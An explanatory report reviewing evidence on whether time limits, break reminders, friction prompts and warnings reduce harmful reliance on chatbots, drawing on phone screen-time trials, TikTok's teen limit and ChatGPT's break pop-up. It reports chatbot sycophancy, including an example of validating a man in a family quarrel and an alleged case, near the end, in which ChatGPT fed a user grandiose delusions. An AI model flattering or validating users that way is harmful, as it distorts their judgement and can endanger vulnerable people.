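# Do user-side self-regulation tools reduce harmful reliance on chatbots?

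## What harmful reliance is and what the tools are meant to change

Harmful reliance on a chatbot is use that leaves a person worse off by their own standards, through bad decisions, lost skills, emotional dependence or less human contact. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are programs that converse in ordinary language, using large language models trained on vast amounts of text to predict which words come next. People use them to write, look things up, plan, get advice and sometimes for company. By October 2025, more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to the technology newsletter Platformer.

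Some users worry that they rely on chatbots too much. Developers can respond by changing the model, for instance by training it to flatter less or to admit when it is unsure. User-side tools, such as time limits, break reminders, charts of past use and warnings, work through the user's own choices or attention and leave the model's behaviour as it is. They can come from a company, like a break reminder from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or from the user, like a rule that a student writes on a sticky note.

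### Three problems under one name

Overreliance means accepting a chatbot's output when it is wrong or when one's own judgement would have done better, for example by copying a museum's incorrect opening hours into an itinerary. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 people a quiz, an article to summarise and a trip to plan, along with a chatbot whose answers contained planted, plausible errors. They then looked at how much of the false material remained in the finished work. The people who let the most through copied and pasted a lot and tended not to read the task carefully. Some of them hesitated over a false answer and asked the chatbot a follow-up question but still accepted the answer, which suggests that a moment's doubt may not be enough to prevent overreliance.

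Overreliance is something a person does. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, keep it apart from trust, which is an attitude. A lawyer with a deadline may have doubts about a chatbot and still paste in its citations. (One of their examples is a court brief that cited six cases that did not exist.)

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter users even when they are wrong. A man quarrels with his sister, tells a chatbot his side, reads that his anger is completely understandable and stops returning her calls. The exchange may contain no false facts, but his view of himself has shifted. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a study of flattery in language models, covers such cases by defining sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's word for the value people derive from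 their self-image. This definition includes tactful silence as well as praise.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) covers online discussions in which some ChatGPT users worried that constant validation lets people feel justified in cutting off relationships. About 9.5% of the discussions raised serious concerns about sycophancy, and about 10% were positive about it. Researchers measure sycophancy in different ways, according to *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). Some count agreement with false statements, while others count how often a chatbot takes the user's side in a personal conflict, so a remedy may work on one measure but not the other.

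Emotional dependence means needing a chatbot for comfort or company so much that its absence distresses the person or other relationships suffer. An example is a woman who used to ring a friend after a bad day, now talks to a companion app instead, and panics when the app is down. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, but warns that such cases are hard to detect and that the figure could change. Platformer put the number of people at 1.2 million.

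Attachment to a chatbot is not in itself harmful, though. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) read 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. They marked signs of emotional reliance, such as sharing private details or letting the chatbot decide whether a worry was reasonable, separately from signs of harm. They found signs of reliance in 63.2% of the conversations and signs of harm in 10.5%. However, confiding in a chatbot is a very weak sign of reliance, and the harm figure includes only what appears in a transcript, so it would miss a friendship that lapsed without being mentioned.

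Human contact can also shrink with no attachment at all, because someone asks a chatbot what they would once have asked a colleague. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested this with a deactivation experiment, a trial in which randomly chosen users give up a service for a time and researchers compare them with users who keep it. (Here the comparison group gave it up for a single day.)

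### The tools and what each could reach

Many of these tools are older than today's chatbots. Lyngs (2019), in *Self-Control in Cyberspace*, catalogued 367 apps and browser extensions that help people control their use of phones and computers. The main types, applied to chatbots, are as follows.

| Tool | How it works | Problem it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Caps the time a person spends with the chatbot | Emotional dependence and displaced contact |
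| Break reminder | Interrupts a long session and suggests stopping | Emotional dependence and displaced contact, if the person stops |
| Self-audit | The user reviews their own use, from memory, logs or a dashboard | Any of them, if the person recognises the problem |
| Friction prompt | Adds a pause, question or extra step before the user can ask for, see or use an answer | Mainly overreliance |
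| Personal usage policy | The user decides in advance when, for what and how to use the chatbot | Any of them, depending on the rule |
| Warning | Tells the user that the chatbot makes mistakes or flatters | Overreliance and sycophancy |

A limit can be soft, meaning the user can dismiss it at once, or hard, meaning it blocks use or lifts only after a delay. People who choose a hard limit for themselves are using a commitment device, a constraint they accept now to restrict what they can do later, when they are more tempted.

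A time limit reduces how long someone uses a chatbot but does not change its answers. The man who fell out with his sister needs only about two minutes to hear the chatbot agree with him, so a limit of 20 minutes a day would not prevent that. The same limit might do more for the woman with the companion app because it frees part of her evening, although she may still not ring her friend.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes two broad approaches to reducing overreliance, which are getting people to weigh the evidence for themselves and helping them understand how reliable the system is. Friction prompts mostly take the first approach, and warnings take the second. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) sorted 73 friction designs by mechanism. Some designs require a contribution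 from the user, some restrict access to content, and some reshape the output, for example by limiting the chatbot to one sentence at a time. Designs that reshape the output are a borderline case for this report because they change the chatbot's answers. Chen and Gero wanted people to put more of their own thinking into using chatbots, and were clear that they did not want to discourage chatbot use.

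Sycophancy looks like the hardest of the three to address with user-side tools, because it is a trait of the model, which these tools by definition don't change. A warning can prompt the man to discount the chatbot's sympathy, but he won't know by how much, and he has no franker answer to compare it with.

### From switching a tool on to being better off

For any of these tools to help, the person has to adopt it and not dismiss it. The tool then has to change their chatbot use or the attention they bring to it. That change has to improve their judgement or wellbeing, and the improvement has to last. A study can show one of these steps convincingly without establishing the others.

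Losses at each step multiply. In an invented example, a company offers a daily limit to 1,000 users, and 200 switch it on. Of those, 120 dismiss it whenever it appears, which leaves 80 who heed it. If the limit lowers their loneliness by 5 points on a 100-point scale, the average fall across all 1,000 users is 80 × 5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.4 points. If half of the 80 return to their old habits and previous level of loneliness within three months, the average fall shrinks to 0.2 points. A trial that made everyone keep the limit would correctly report a fall of 5 points, and the company would correctly report an initial fall of 0.4 points across everyone offered it.

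The average also doesn't show who benefits. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 rely on the chatbot harmfully (another invented figure). If they adopt and dismiss the limit at the same rates as everyone else, it reaches four of them. The real number could be higher, because worried people may be more likely to adopt the limit, or lower, because the people who most want another hour have the most reason to dismiss it.

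Actual chatbot use is uneven enough for this to matter. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week trial, participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, while the heaviest user averaged 27.7. In the conversations Nguyen and colleagues read, five transcripts contained about 61% of the messages with signs of emotional reliance.

### Less use and less harm

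Time spent is easy to measure, but harm usually isn't. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025), which matched TikTok users' survey answers to their viewing records, states that harms "are not evident in the log data". The same is true of chatbots. A programmer who uses one for four hours a day and tests every piece of code may come to no harm, while someone who asks one question a month, about whether two medicines are safe to take together, may end up in hospital after acting on a wrong answer. A time limit would restrict only the programmer.

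This is why research on overreliance tends not to define it by the amount of use. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a study of software engineers, judges overreliance by whether people adjust their trust to what the system can and can't do. Time spent with a chatbot still matters for displaced contact, because it leaves less time for other people. But even there it is a rough guide. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people's daily time with AI did not predict how much less lonely they became without it.

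Heavy chatbot use can be good for the user. Underreliance, which means rejecting correct output, can do as much harm as overreliance, according to *The Decision to Verify* (2026). The sensible aim is therefore appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. This is easier to apply to a quiz than to a decision such as whether to leave a job, where no one knows the correct answer. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest judging by outcomes instead. They call reliance appropriate if the person relied on the chatbot and got the result they wanted, and overreliance if they relied on it and did not. But luck also affects outcomes, so a person can follow sound advice and still get a bad result.

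### Reading the numbers

When a study finds that a tool reduced use, it matters whether participants estimated their use or software logged it. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies Between Logged and Self-Reported Digital...*, pooled studies that measured media use both ways. The two measures correlated at 0.38, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The average estimate was within 5% of the logged average in only three of 49 comparisons, and the rest were too high as often as too low. Questionnaires about problematic use correlated even more weakly with the logs, at 0.25. Perhaps those questionnaires are poor measures, or perhaps problematic use has little to do with hours.

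In a trial by Zhao and colleagues, one group gave up AI for two weeks. Two weeks after the trial ended, that group reported spending clearly less time on AI than the comparison group did. But about three-quarters of those who answered the follow-up survey also shared their ChatGPT records, and these showed no significant difference between the groups.

People's descriptions of their own dependence are also questionable. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent on chatbots, but they did not score as dependent on the existing scales. It isn't clear whether the scales or the self-descriptions are missing something, and a self-audit from memory has the same problem.

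Studies often report a standardised effect, written d or beta, which gives a difference in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how spread out people's scores are; on a typical bell-shaped scale, about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. In *Meaningful Associations Redux*, Dick, Comer and colleagues (2025) compared the heights of 30 young men and 30 young women and found a difference of 0.86 standard deviations. This is a large difference, and it means that a randomly picked man is taller than a randomly picked woman about 72% of the time. In Zhao and colleagues' study, participants who spent two weeks without AI were less lonely than the comparison group by 0.10 standard deviations. A randomly picked person from the group without AI would therefore be less lonely than one from the comparison group about 53% of the time, compared with 50%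 if the groups did not differ.

Small effects can still be worth having. The statistics primer *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* gives the example of a programme that reliably lowers suicide rates with an effect size of 0.1. But small effects are hard to detect. If the loneliness scale in the invented example has a standard deviation of 20 points, the 5-point fall is an effect size of 0.25, and a trial needs about 250 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. The 0.4-point fall is an effect size of 0.02, and a trial needs about 39,000 people per group for the same chance.

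A 95% confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026), a review of 55 studies, found that people, including those with statistical training, commonly misread this as a 95% chance that a particular interval contains the true value. Calculated from the published figures, the interval around the loneliness effect of 0.10 runs from roughly 0.01 to 0.19, so the true benefit could be close to zero or nearly twice the reported estimate.

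An interval that includes zero does not rule out an effect, either. For the ChatGPT records in the same trial, the figures imply a range from about one standard deviation less time to three-quarters of a standard deviation more. That range is too wide to confirm or refute what people said about their own use.

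## Screen-time limits on phones and on TikTok

In a large American experiment, people who could set their own screen-time limits cut their social media use by about 16%. When TikTok gave teenagers a 60-minute limit, their time on the app fell by 1.4%, according to US states that have sued the company. Neither limit changed the apps, but the two differed in who chose the number of minutes, how much help people had in setting the limit up, and how easily they could get past it. All three differences are likely to matter for chatbots too.

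### Limits that people chose for themselves

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, ran the American experiment between March and July 2020. They recruited adults through Facebook and Instagram adverts that gave no hint of the topic, and asked them to install Phone Dashboard, an Android app made for the study. Every five seconds it recorded which app was on the screen, so the main results do not depend on people's own estimates. The analysis covers 1,933 people and concentrates on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up an average of 153 minutes a day at the start. (Calling all of this "social media" is a little loose, because it includes browsers. It also leaves out TikTok.)

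The researchers gave a random 60% of participants a feature for setting a daily limit on any app. In a survey, they asked these participants what limits they would like, showed them how to enter those limits and encouraged them to do so. Setting limits was optional and unpaid. Phone Dashboard warned users five minutes and one minute before an app's time ran out, then shut that app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, but most people could get extra time, usually after a wait.

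About 89% of people with the feature set at least one limit that would have reduced their earlier use, and 78% still had one in the last three weeks, well after the final survey. Over 12 weeks, people with the feature spent 22 minutes a day less (16%) on the six apps than people without it. The effect shrank only slightly, to 19 minutes in the final week, so novelty probably doesn't explain it.

Participants also made a series of choices between keeping the feature for three more weeks and receiving various sums of money. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep it. About 42% would not give up anything, and 20% would give up more than $10.

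About half of the time people saved went to other apps on the same phone, which they had been less likely to limit. Use of those apps rose by 12 minutes a day, so total phone use fell by roughly 10 minutes a day, out of an average of 333. Participants also reported spending about four minutes more on the six services on computers and other devices, although that increase was only marginally significant. The limits may suit someone who mainly wants to use Facebook less, but they do much less for someone who wants to free up time.

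Participants reported how happy, satisfied, anxious, depressed, focused and distracted they had been and how well they had slept. The group with limits scored only 0.04 standard deviations better on these measures of wellbeing, a difference that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.18). Even if the difference is real, a randomly picked person with limits would be better off than one without them only about 51% of the time.

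People with the feature reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep or using the phone for longer than they intended, and a smaller gap between their actual and desired phone use. If harm means being worse off by one's own standards, the smaller gap counts as a gain even without any rise in happiness. The combined improvement on the survey measures was two to three times as large among people who started with more interest in cutting down or more signs of addiction. This is encouraging, because a tool can easily help mainly people who don't need it much.

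### Where the 31% estimate comes from

Allcott and colleagues also offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the six apps over three weeks. Some of these participants also had the limits. During the payment period, the group offered payments used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the comparison group, a 39% reduction. The difference was 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments stopped and 12 minutes, or about 8%, in the three weeks after that. The group's wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations, but this result weakens when the researchers correct for the number of outcomes they tested.

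Payment is of limited use as a self-regulation tool because somebody has to provide the money. But together with the limits, it let the researchers estimate that 31% of social media use comes from self-control problems, meaning use beyond what people would choose for themselves in advance. This figure comes from an economic model; limits did not cut any group's use by that amount in the experiment.

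In the model, temptation makes each hour on the apps feel worth more in the moment than it did when people planned their use, so they use the apps for longer than they planned. Payments of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or about 22 minutes for each dollar. The limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day in the first three weeks. If the limits did this by removing all of the temptation, the temptation was worth about $1.09 an hour, because a charge of that size would have reduced use by the same amount.

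The model then adds habit. Judging by how slowly the effect of the payments wore off, an extra minute a day for three weeks directly adds 0.34 minutes a day over the next three weeks, 0.10 over the three after that, and so on, for a total of about 0.49. Those extra minutes strengthen the habit in turn, so a lasting extra minute eventually grows to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.49), or about two minutes. The 24.3 minutes therefore grow to about 48, which is 31% of the 153 minutes people started with.

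One of the experiment's results doesn't fit the model well. If habits worked as the model assumes, the effect of the limits should have grown as people's habits weakened, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues point this out and suggest that motivation may have faded or that habits respond differently to limits than to money. Most of the other assumptions they tried gave estimates above 31%. Still, the 16% is the tool's measured effect, while the 31% is a prediction of what would happen if self-control problems disappeared altogether.

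The model also implies a loss from overuse of only about 22 cents a day per person, or $4.62 over three weeks, close to the $4.20 that people would give up for the limits. But overuse varies widely between people. In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that it was less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

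### Commitment and flexibility

Every commitment device involves some trade-off between commitment and flexibility. Suppose a woman has used up her 30-minute daily limit on Instagram when she needs to look in her messages for a friend's address to get to a party. If she can't lift the limit, she may miss the party and delete the tool the next morning. If she can lift it with one tap, it won't help her much on nights when she only wants to scroll.

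One way to ease it is to let the woman have more time, but only after a wait. If temptation fades quickly, a choice about what to do several minutes from now will be closer to what she would want on reflection. She can also still get the address. To test this, the researchers randomly split the people with limits into five groups of about equal size. One group could extend a limit immediately, three had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and the last could not extend it at all.

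A comparison of these groups would be the most useful result for anyone designing a limit. Allcott and colleagues are working on it with Peter Maxted and Carl Meyer, but in June 2026 they listed that paper as forthcoming and gave no results for the separate groups. For now, the 22 minutes is an average across five tools, about a fifth of which were soft limits, so a company can't use it to judge whether a two-minute wait is enough.

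There is some indirect evidence of how much the flexibility weakened the limits. Applied to people's earlier use, the limits they chose would have removed 53 minutes a day across all their apps. Use of the six main apps actually fell by only 22 minutes a day, mostly because people gave themselves extra time. But only about 4% opted out of the limits permanently. A stricter tool might have reduced use more among those who kept it and led more people to opt out, but that is a guess until the comparison is available.

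The surveys took people through setting up the limits step by step, and the researchers also warn that just offering the feature would probably have had a smaller effect. At the start of the study, only 5% of people said they used an app to limit their phone use.

The average reduction in screen time could depend heavily on how many people set a limit. If 89% take-up produced an average cut of 22 minutes, each person who set a limit cut about 25 minutes. With 5% take-up and the same cut per person, the average across everyone would be little more than a minute. People who seek out a limit may be more motivated than average and cut more, but they would have to cut far more to make up the difference.

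### Reminders and pauses

Most of the limits built into phones, including Apple's Screen Time and Google's Digital Wellbeing, are soft, meaning that users can override them. Wellspent, an iPhone app, sets a stronger soft limit. Its users choose their problem apps, a daily allowance for each, and how long they can scroll before a reminder fills the screen. The reminder suggests an activity they picked in advance, such as reading or exercise, but they can dismiss it and keep scrolling.

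In *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App*, Mertens, Brockmeier and colleagues (2026) tested the app Wellspent with 70 adults, mostly students and young professionals. After a week of normal use, a randomly chosen half had Wellspent for a week and could keep it for a second. The researchers estimated that it cut time on each person's most problematic app, usually Instagram, by 29 minutes a day.

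That is a bigger fall than with Phone Dashboard, even though Wellspent blocked nothing. However, only 45 of the 70 people supplied screen-time figures, which they copied from their phones. The Wellspent group also had more room to fall, since it started at 77 minutes a day and ended at 46, while the comparison group went from 59 to 63. Wellspent GmbH, the company behind the app, is listed among the authors' affiliations and gave participants a year's premium account.

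The main outcome, chosen in advance, was a six-question scale of problematic social media use, with questions such as how often social media has harmed a person's work or studies. Scores did not clearly improve. The result was at the threshold of statistical significance and passed it only after the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as age and sex. Answers to one extra question, about how often people found their smartphone use problematic, did improve. An earlier paper from the same project found no overall effect on wellbeing, mood or stress, although people who began with more problematic phone use reported less stress.

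People heeded about a third of the reminders, meaning they did not dismiss them and carry on within a minute. They received 19,522 reminders in the first week, or roughly 80 per person per day, so some of the "heeded" ones must have arrived just as people were about to put the phone down anyway. Some participants complained that reminders came back after they had dismissed them, and one described lengthening the interval whenever they wanted a longer session. Still, about three-quarters of the group kept using Wellspent in the optional week.

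One Sec uses delays for the same reason as Phone Dashboard, but imposes them before any scrolling starts. When someone opens a chosen app, One Sec makes them wait through a short breathing pause and then asks whether they still want to go in. Mertens and colleagues cite a field study in which the pause reduced Instagram use and increased people's sense of control without much frustration. That study compared people with themselves over time, which makes it harder to separate the effect of the pause from the effect of deciding to cut down.

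In *A Mobile Intervention for Self-Efficacious and Goal-Directed Smartphone Use*, Keller, Roitzheim and colleagues (2021) tested a 20-day app programme of exercises on using a phone in line with one's goals against a plain request to plan at least one phone-free hour a day, which nothing enforced. Both groups cut their phone time and reported less problematic use, and the programme did no better than the request. A simple personal rule may work as well as a carefully designed app, or people who sign up for such a study and stay in it may cut down anyway. The trial can't separate these explanations, because no group went without help and fewer than half of the 232 people who enrolled were still answering questions at the end. The Wellspent trial offers weak evidence for the second, since confidence in controlling one's social media use rose by a similar amount in the group that had no help.

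### Why the pooled effects look so large

Researchers have reported much larger effects for interventions against "digital addiction". In *Effectiveness of Interventions for Internet, Smartphone, and Gaming Addictions*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026) combined 29 meta-analyses, which are studies that pool the results of earlier ones, and found that interventions reduced symptoms by 1.44 standard deviations. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.8 counts as a large effect.

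Very little of this evidence concerns apps. Of the 52 pooled effects, 31 came from psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and 14 from exercise programmes. Only four of the 52 concerned smartphone addiction. Weekly therapy for compulsive gaming is quite different from a pop-up on Instagram. In the Phone Dashboard study, limits and payments had effects of 0.08 to 0.16 standard deviations on a similar outcome, signs of smartphone addiction. That is at most about a tenth of the pooled effect.

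The average is also hard to interpret. About 95% of the variation in results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance, so 1.44 does not describe any particular treatment well. Effects were much larger when the comparison group got no treatment (2.45) than when comparison groups were mixed (1.12). The results also suggested that small or disappointing studies had gone unpublished, and correcting for this lowered the average to 1.09. Zhang and colleagues rated 25 of the 29 meta-analyses as critically low in quality. *Interventions for Digital Addiction* (Lu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) applied stricter criteria and kept only five meta-analyses. It graded the evidence as weak for 19 of the 21 effects it examined and found no significant effect for the other two.

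*Achieving Digital Wellbeing Through Digital Self-Control Tools* (Monge Roffarello and De Russis, 2023) is a better guide because it pools studies of timers, blockers and similar tools. Overall, the tools led to a small to medium reduction in time spent. The typical study had 36 participants, often university students, and most studies were short and lacked a control group or later follow-up. The pooled result covers only time spent, so it doesn't show whether anyone was better off.

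In *Smartphone and Social Media Interventions*, Yap, Fokas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 70 interventions that might help people aged 10 to 24. Their most promising group included apps that add a pause before social media opens, but they warned that the evidence rarely covers more than three months. Across the whole field, follow-up beyond six months was rare, and where it existed the effects had often weakened. They also found that the interventions with good trials had reached few people, while the tools that reach millions, including platforms' built-in limits, mostly had no independent evaluation.

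### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

TikTok's limit for teenagers is a partial exception, because lawsuits made some of the company's own test results public. In 2023 TikTok gave users under 18 a default limit of 60 minutes a day. When they reached it, a prompt appeared, and they could enter a passcode to continue. According to complaints that US states later filed, TikTok's testing found that the prompt reduced average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. The complaints also allege that TikTok measured the tool's success by whether it improved public trust in the platform, not by how much time teenagers saved. These allegations come from one side of a legal dispute and are based on documents that the states chose to quote.

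If the numbers are right, the prompt did little to limit use. If every teenager had stopped at 60 minutes, average use would have fallen by at least 48.5 minutes, to 60 or less. The prompt reduced it by 1.5 minutes, about 3% of that. By the same rough measure, Phone Dashboard achieved about 40% of the reduction that would have occurred if its users had kept to their limits.

TikTok's motives may not explain the whole difference. Phone Dashboard's users were adults who had set their own limits, with help, after thinking about how much they wanted to use each app. A 16-year-old who has never wanted to stop at an hour has made no earlier decision that the prompt could help them keep. Allcott and colleagues suggest in their 2026 brief that adolescents may not have settled views about how much social media is good for them, and so may have little use for commitment devices.

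The same brief proposes that governments could require platforms to include default limits that users can adjust or turn off. A default removes the problem of take-up, since nobody has to look for the tool, but users can still dismiss it, as they can with TikTok's prompt. The requirement would need to specify how hard the limit should be to get past, or a company could comply with something as easy to get past as TikTok's passcode.

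European regulators have made a similar criticism. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create and take effective steps to reduce them. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken this law through features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission wrote in a press release, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), that the app's time-management tools do not seem to help users control their use because they are "easy to dismiss and introduce limited friction". It also had doubts about parental controls because they take time and skill to set up.

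The Commission wants TikTok to go beyond a firmer prompt and change the basic design of the service, for instance by disabling infinite scroll over time, adding effective breaks, including at night, and adapting its recommendations. A Los Angeles jury also considered design when it found Meta and Google negligent in March 2026. The Commission's press release gives no usage figures, so outsiders can't check how it judged the tools.

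A TikTok spokesperson called the finding a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and promised to challenge it by every available means (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok can respond before the Commission decides, and earlier cases have taken a year or more. A final decision against TikTok could bring a fine of up to 6% of its parent company ByteDance's worldwide turnover.

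In November 2026 the Commission added a preliminary finding about what TikTok shows people. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, describes the concern that the feed keeps recommending similar videos until a user is watching a harmful sequence on a subject such as sadness, isolation or body image. A time limit would shorten the sequence without changing the videos in it.

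### From phones to chatbots

Some of this should carry over to chatbots. A limit that people choose with some help will probably get more use than one hidden in a settings menu, and people will dismiss a limit if they can do so with a tap. Limits on chatbots could also shift more use to other apps. No other app has the same friends in it as Instagram, but someone who reaches a limit on ChatGPT can ask Claude or Gemini the same question a few seconds later. A limit on one chatbot may therefore do little to reduce total chatbot use unless the phone or browser applies it to all of them.

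Chatbots also lack the automatic feed that many social media limits try to interrupt. TikTok supplies the next video automatically, while a chatbot normally waits for the user to type something. Long, absorbing conversations do happen, especially with companion apps, but many people spend too little time on chatbots for a limit to save much. Participants in the four-week ChatGPT trial averaged 5.3 minutes a day, so a 16% cut would have saved them about 50 seconds a day.

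Much chatbot use is also work. People in the Phone Dashboard study most wanted to cut down on Facebook, but on average they did not want to change how much they used email, news or maps. A chatbot that an accountant uses to draft letters is probably closer to email than to Facebook. If a limit locked her out an hour before a deadline, she would override it, and she might be right to. A limit could even increase overreliance, because someone with three minutes left has a reason to paste in the answer without checking it.

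A single conversation can also do harm, such as by giving a wrong answer about mixing two medicines. The economic model behind the 31% leaves this out, because people in the model are harmed only by spending more time than they would have chosen in advance. The Commission's November finding is a closer parallel to this kind of harm than its February one, because it concerns what the service shows people rather than how long they stay.

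Time limits have the most to offer for emotional dependence and displaced human contact, but even there the phone studies give only modest reason for hope. About half of the time people saved on the six apps went to other apps, and their wellbeing hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues' participants became slightly less lonely when they gave up AI for two weeks, but a daily limit is a much milder change. For someone who talks to a companion app late into the night, a 20-minute wait would probably help more than a reminder she can dismiss, as long as she doesn't open a different companion while she waits.

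## Break reminders in ChatGPT

On 4 August 2025, OpenAI began showing a pop-up to people in long ChatGPT sessions. It reads, "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" In the example OpenAI published, the two buttons are labelled "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Neither label mentions stopping, and one tap dismisses the box. The pop-up is an even weaker limit than TikTok's 60-minute prompt, which required teenagers to enter a passcode.

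OpenAI announced the reminders in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) as a way of keeping people in control of their time. It wrote that it does not aim to hold users' attention and that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. It also tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, and hopes satisfied users will subscribe for the long term. Break reminders are compatible with both shorter sessions and repeat use, since a user who takes a break can still return the next day. OpenAI did not say how long a session must last before the reminder appears, only that it would keep adjusting the timing.

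The same announcement covered changes to the model. OpenAI was working to detect distress better, and it wanted ChatGPT to help people think through questions such as whether to leave a boyfriend, instead of answering for them. It has since retired GPT-4o, the model used in several of the cases below, and it reports that GPT-5 cut sycophantic replies from 14.5% to under 6%, according to CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*. Break reminders were still among the safeguards OpenAI listed for CBS in 2026. Because the model was changing too, a comparison of users before and after August 2025 could not isolate the pop-up's effect.

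Neither OpenAI nor anyone else appears to have published data on how the reminder affects chatbot use or wellbeing. There are no public figures for how many people see it or how many stop. On launch day, 9to5Mac (2025) was sceptical that the prompts would work without data to show it. Santa Clara University notes that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, has warned that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. The lack of published results could therefore mean that they were disappointing, or equally that nobody measured the effect.

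### Is time the right target?

OpenAI had some evidence about time spent using ChatGPT before it introduced the reminder. In March 2025, it published two studies with the MIT Media Lab. One was the four-week trial mentioned earlier, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, in which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and 981 people finished.

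The researchers randomly assigned participants to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more engaging one. They also randomly assigned them to receive a personal topic each day, receive an impersonal topic or choose their own. Participants decided how long to continue after five minutes.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month-long study lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. Because participants chose how long they used ChatGPT, this result is not good evidence for break reminders. A man whose girlfriend leaves him in the second week might become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT for longer, but shorter sessions would leave him just as lonely. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a joint summary by OpenAI and the MIT researchers,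 says that these correlations are not causal.

These correlations are also fairly weak. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of −0.22 between time spent and the change in how much people socialised, so differences in time account for roughly 5% of the variation. People who socialised less at the start also went on to use ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), so socialising less may be partly a cause of heavier use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less over the month, and Fang and colleagues could not rule out the holidays as the reason.

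The random assignment slightly changed how much time people spent. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, about 40% more than the 4.4 minutes of people who typed. The engaging-voice group did not have worse outcomes, as it should have if time spent were harmful in itself. This is a weak test, because the gap was under two minutes a day and a pleasant voice may do some good that offsets the extra time. It is still the closest the trial comes to testing the effect of time spent, and the result does not support cutting that time.

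The topic of conversation also mattered. For the same amount of time spent, people given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less emotionally dependent than people who chose their own. Among heavier users, impersonal conversations were associated with more dependence. Break reminders based only on time can't account for these differences.

In the second study, Phang and colleagues ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, looking for emotional signals such as seeking support or using pet names, and collected 4,076 survey replies. They also followed about 6,000 of the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Even among these users, most rarely or never showed most of the signals. The signals appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and for a few people in more than half of conversations. Some users' conversations became more emotional over three months,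 but the researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or events in the users' lives caused the change.

Of the factors Phang and colleagues found, total time was the best predictor of emotional use. Session length may therefore help identify users who might be in trouble, although shortening their sessions may not fix the underlying problem. On this view, a long session is a reasonable time to intervene, but it is unclear whether "take a break" is the right message. Session length is also a crude sign, since a programmer who tests code for four hours gets the same pop-up as someone who has stopped seeing friends.

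Zhao and colleagues did randomise time spent with AI, but only by having people give it up altogether. Fang and colleagues suggest instead a chatbot that becomes more emotionally distant as a person's use grows and encourages them to see other people. That would change the model, and it might not work, because heavy users of the neutral voice were among those who did worse.

### Allan Brooks's three weeks

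Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, averaged more than 14 hours a day on ChatGPT, compared with 27.7 minutes for the heaviest user in the trial. According to Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint* (2025) in his case against OpenAI, Brooks had used ChatGPT since 2023 for emails and other work. In May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded him that he had discovered a mathematical framework that could change the world. It then told him that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet, that the world's fate was in his hands and that signals from his future self showed he could not die. It urged him to alert the US National Security Agency.

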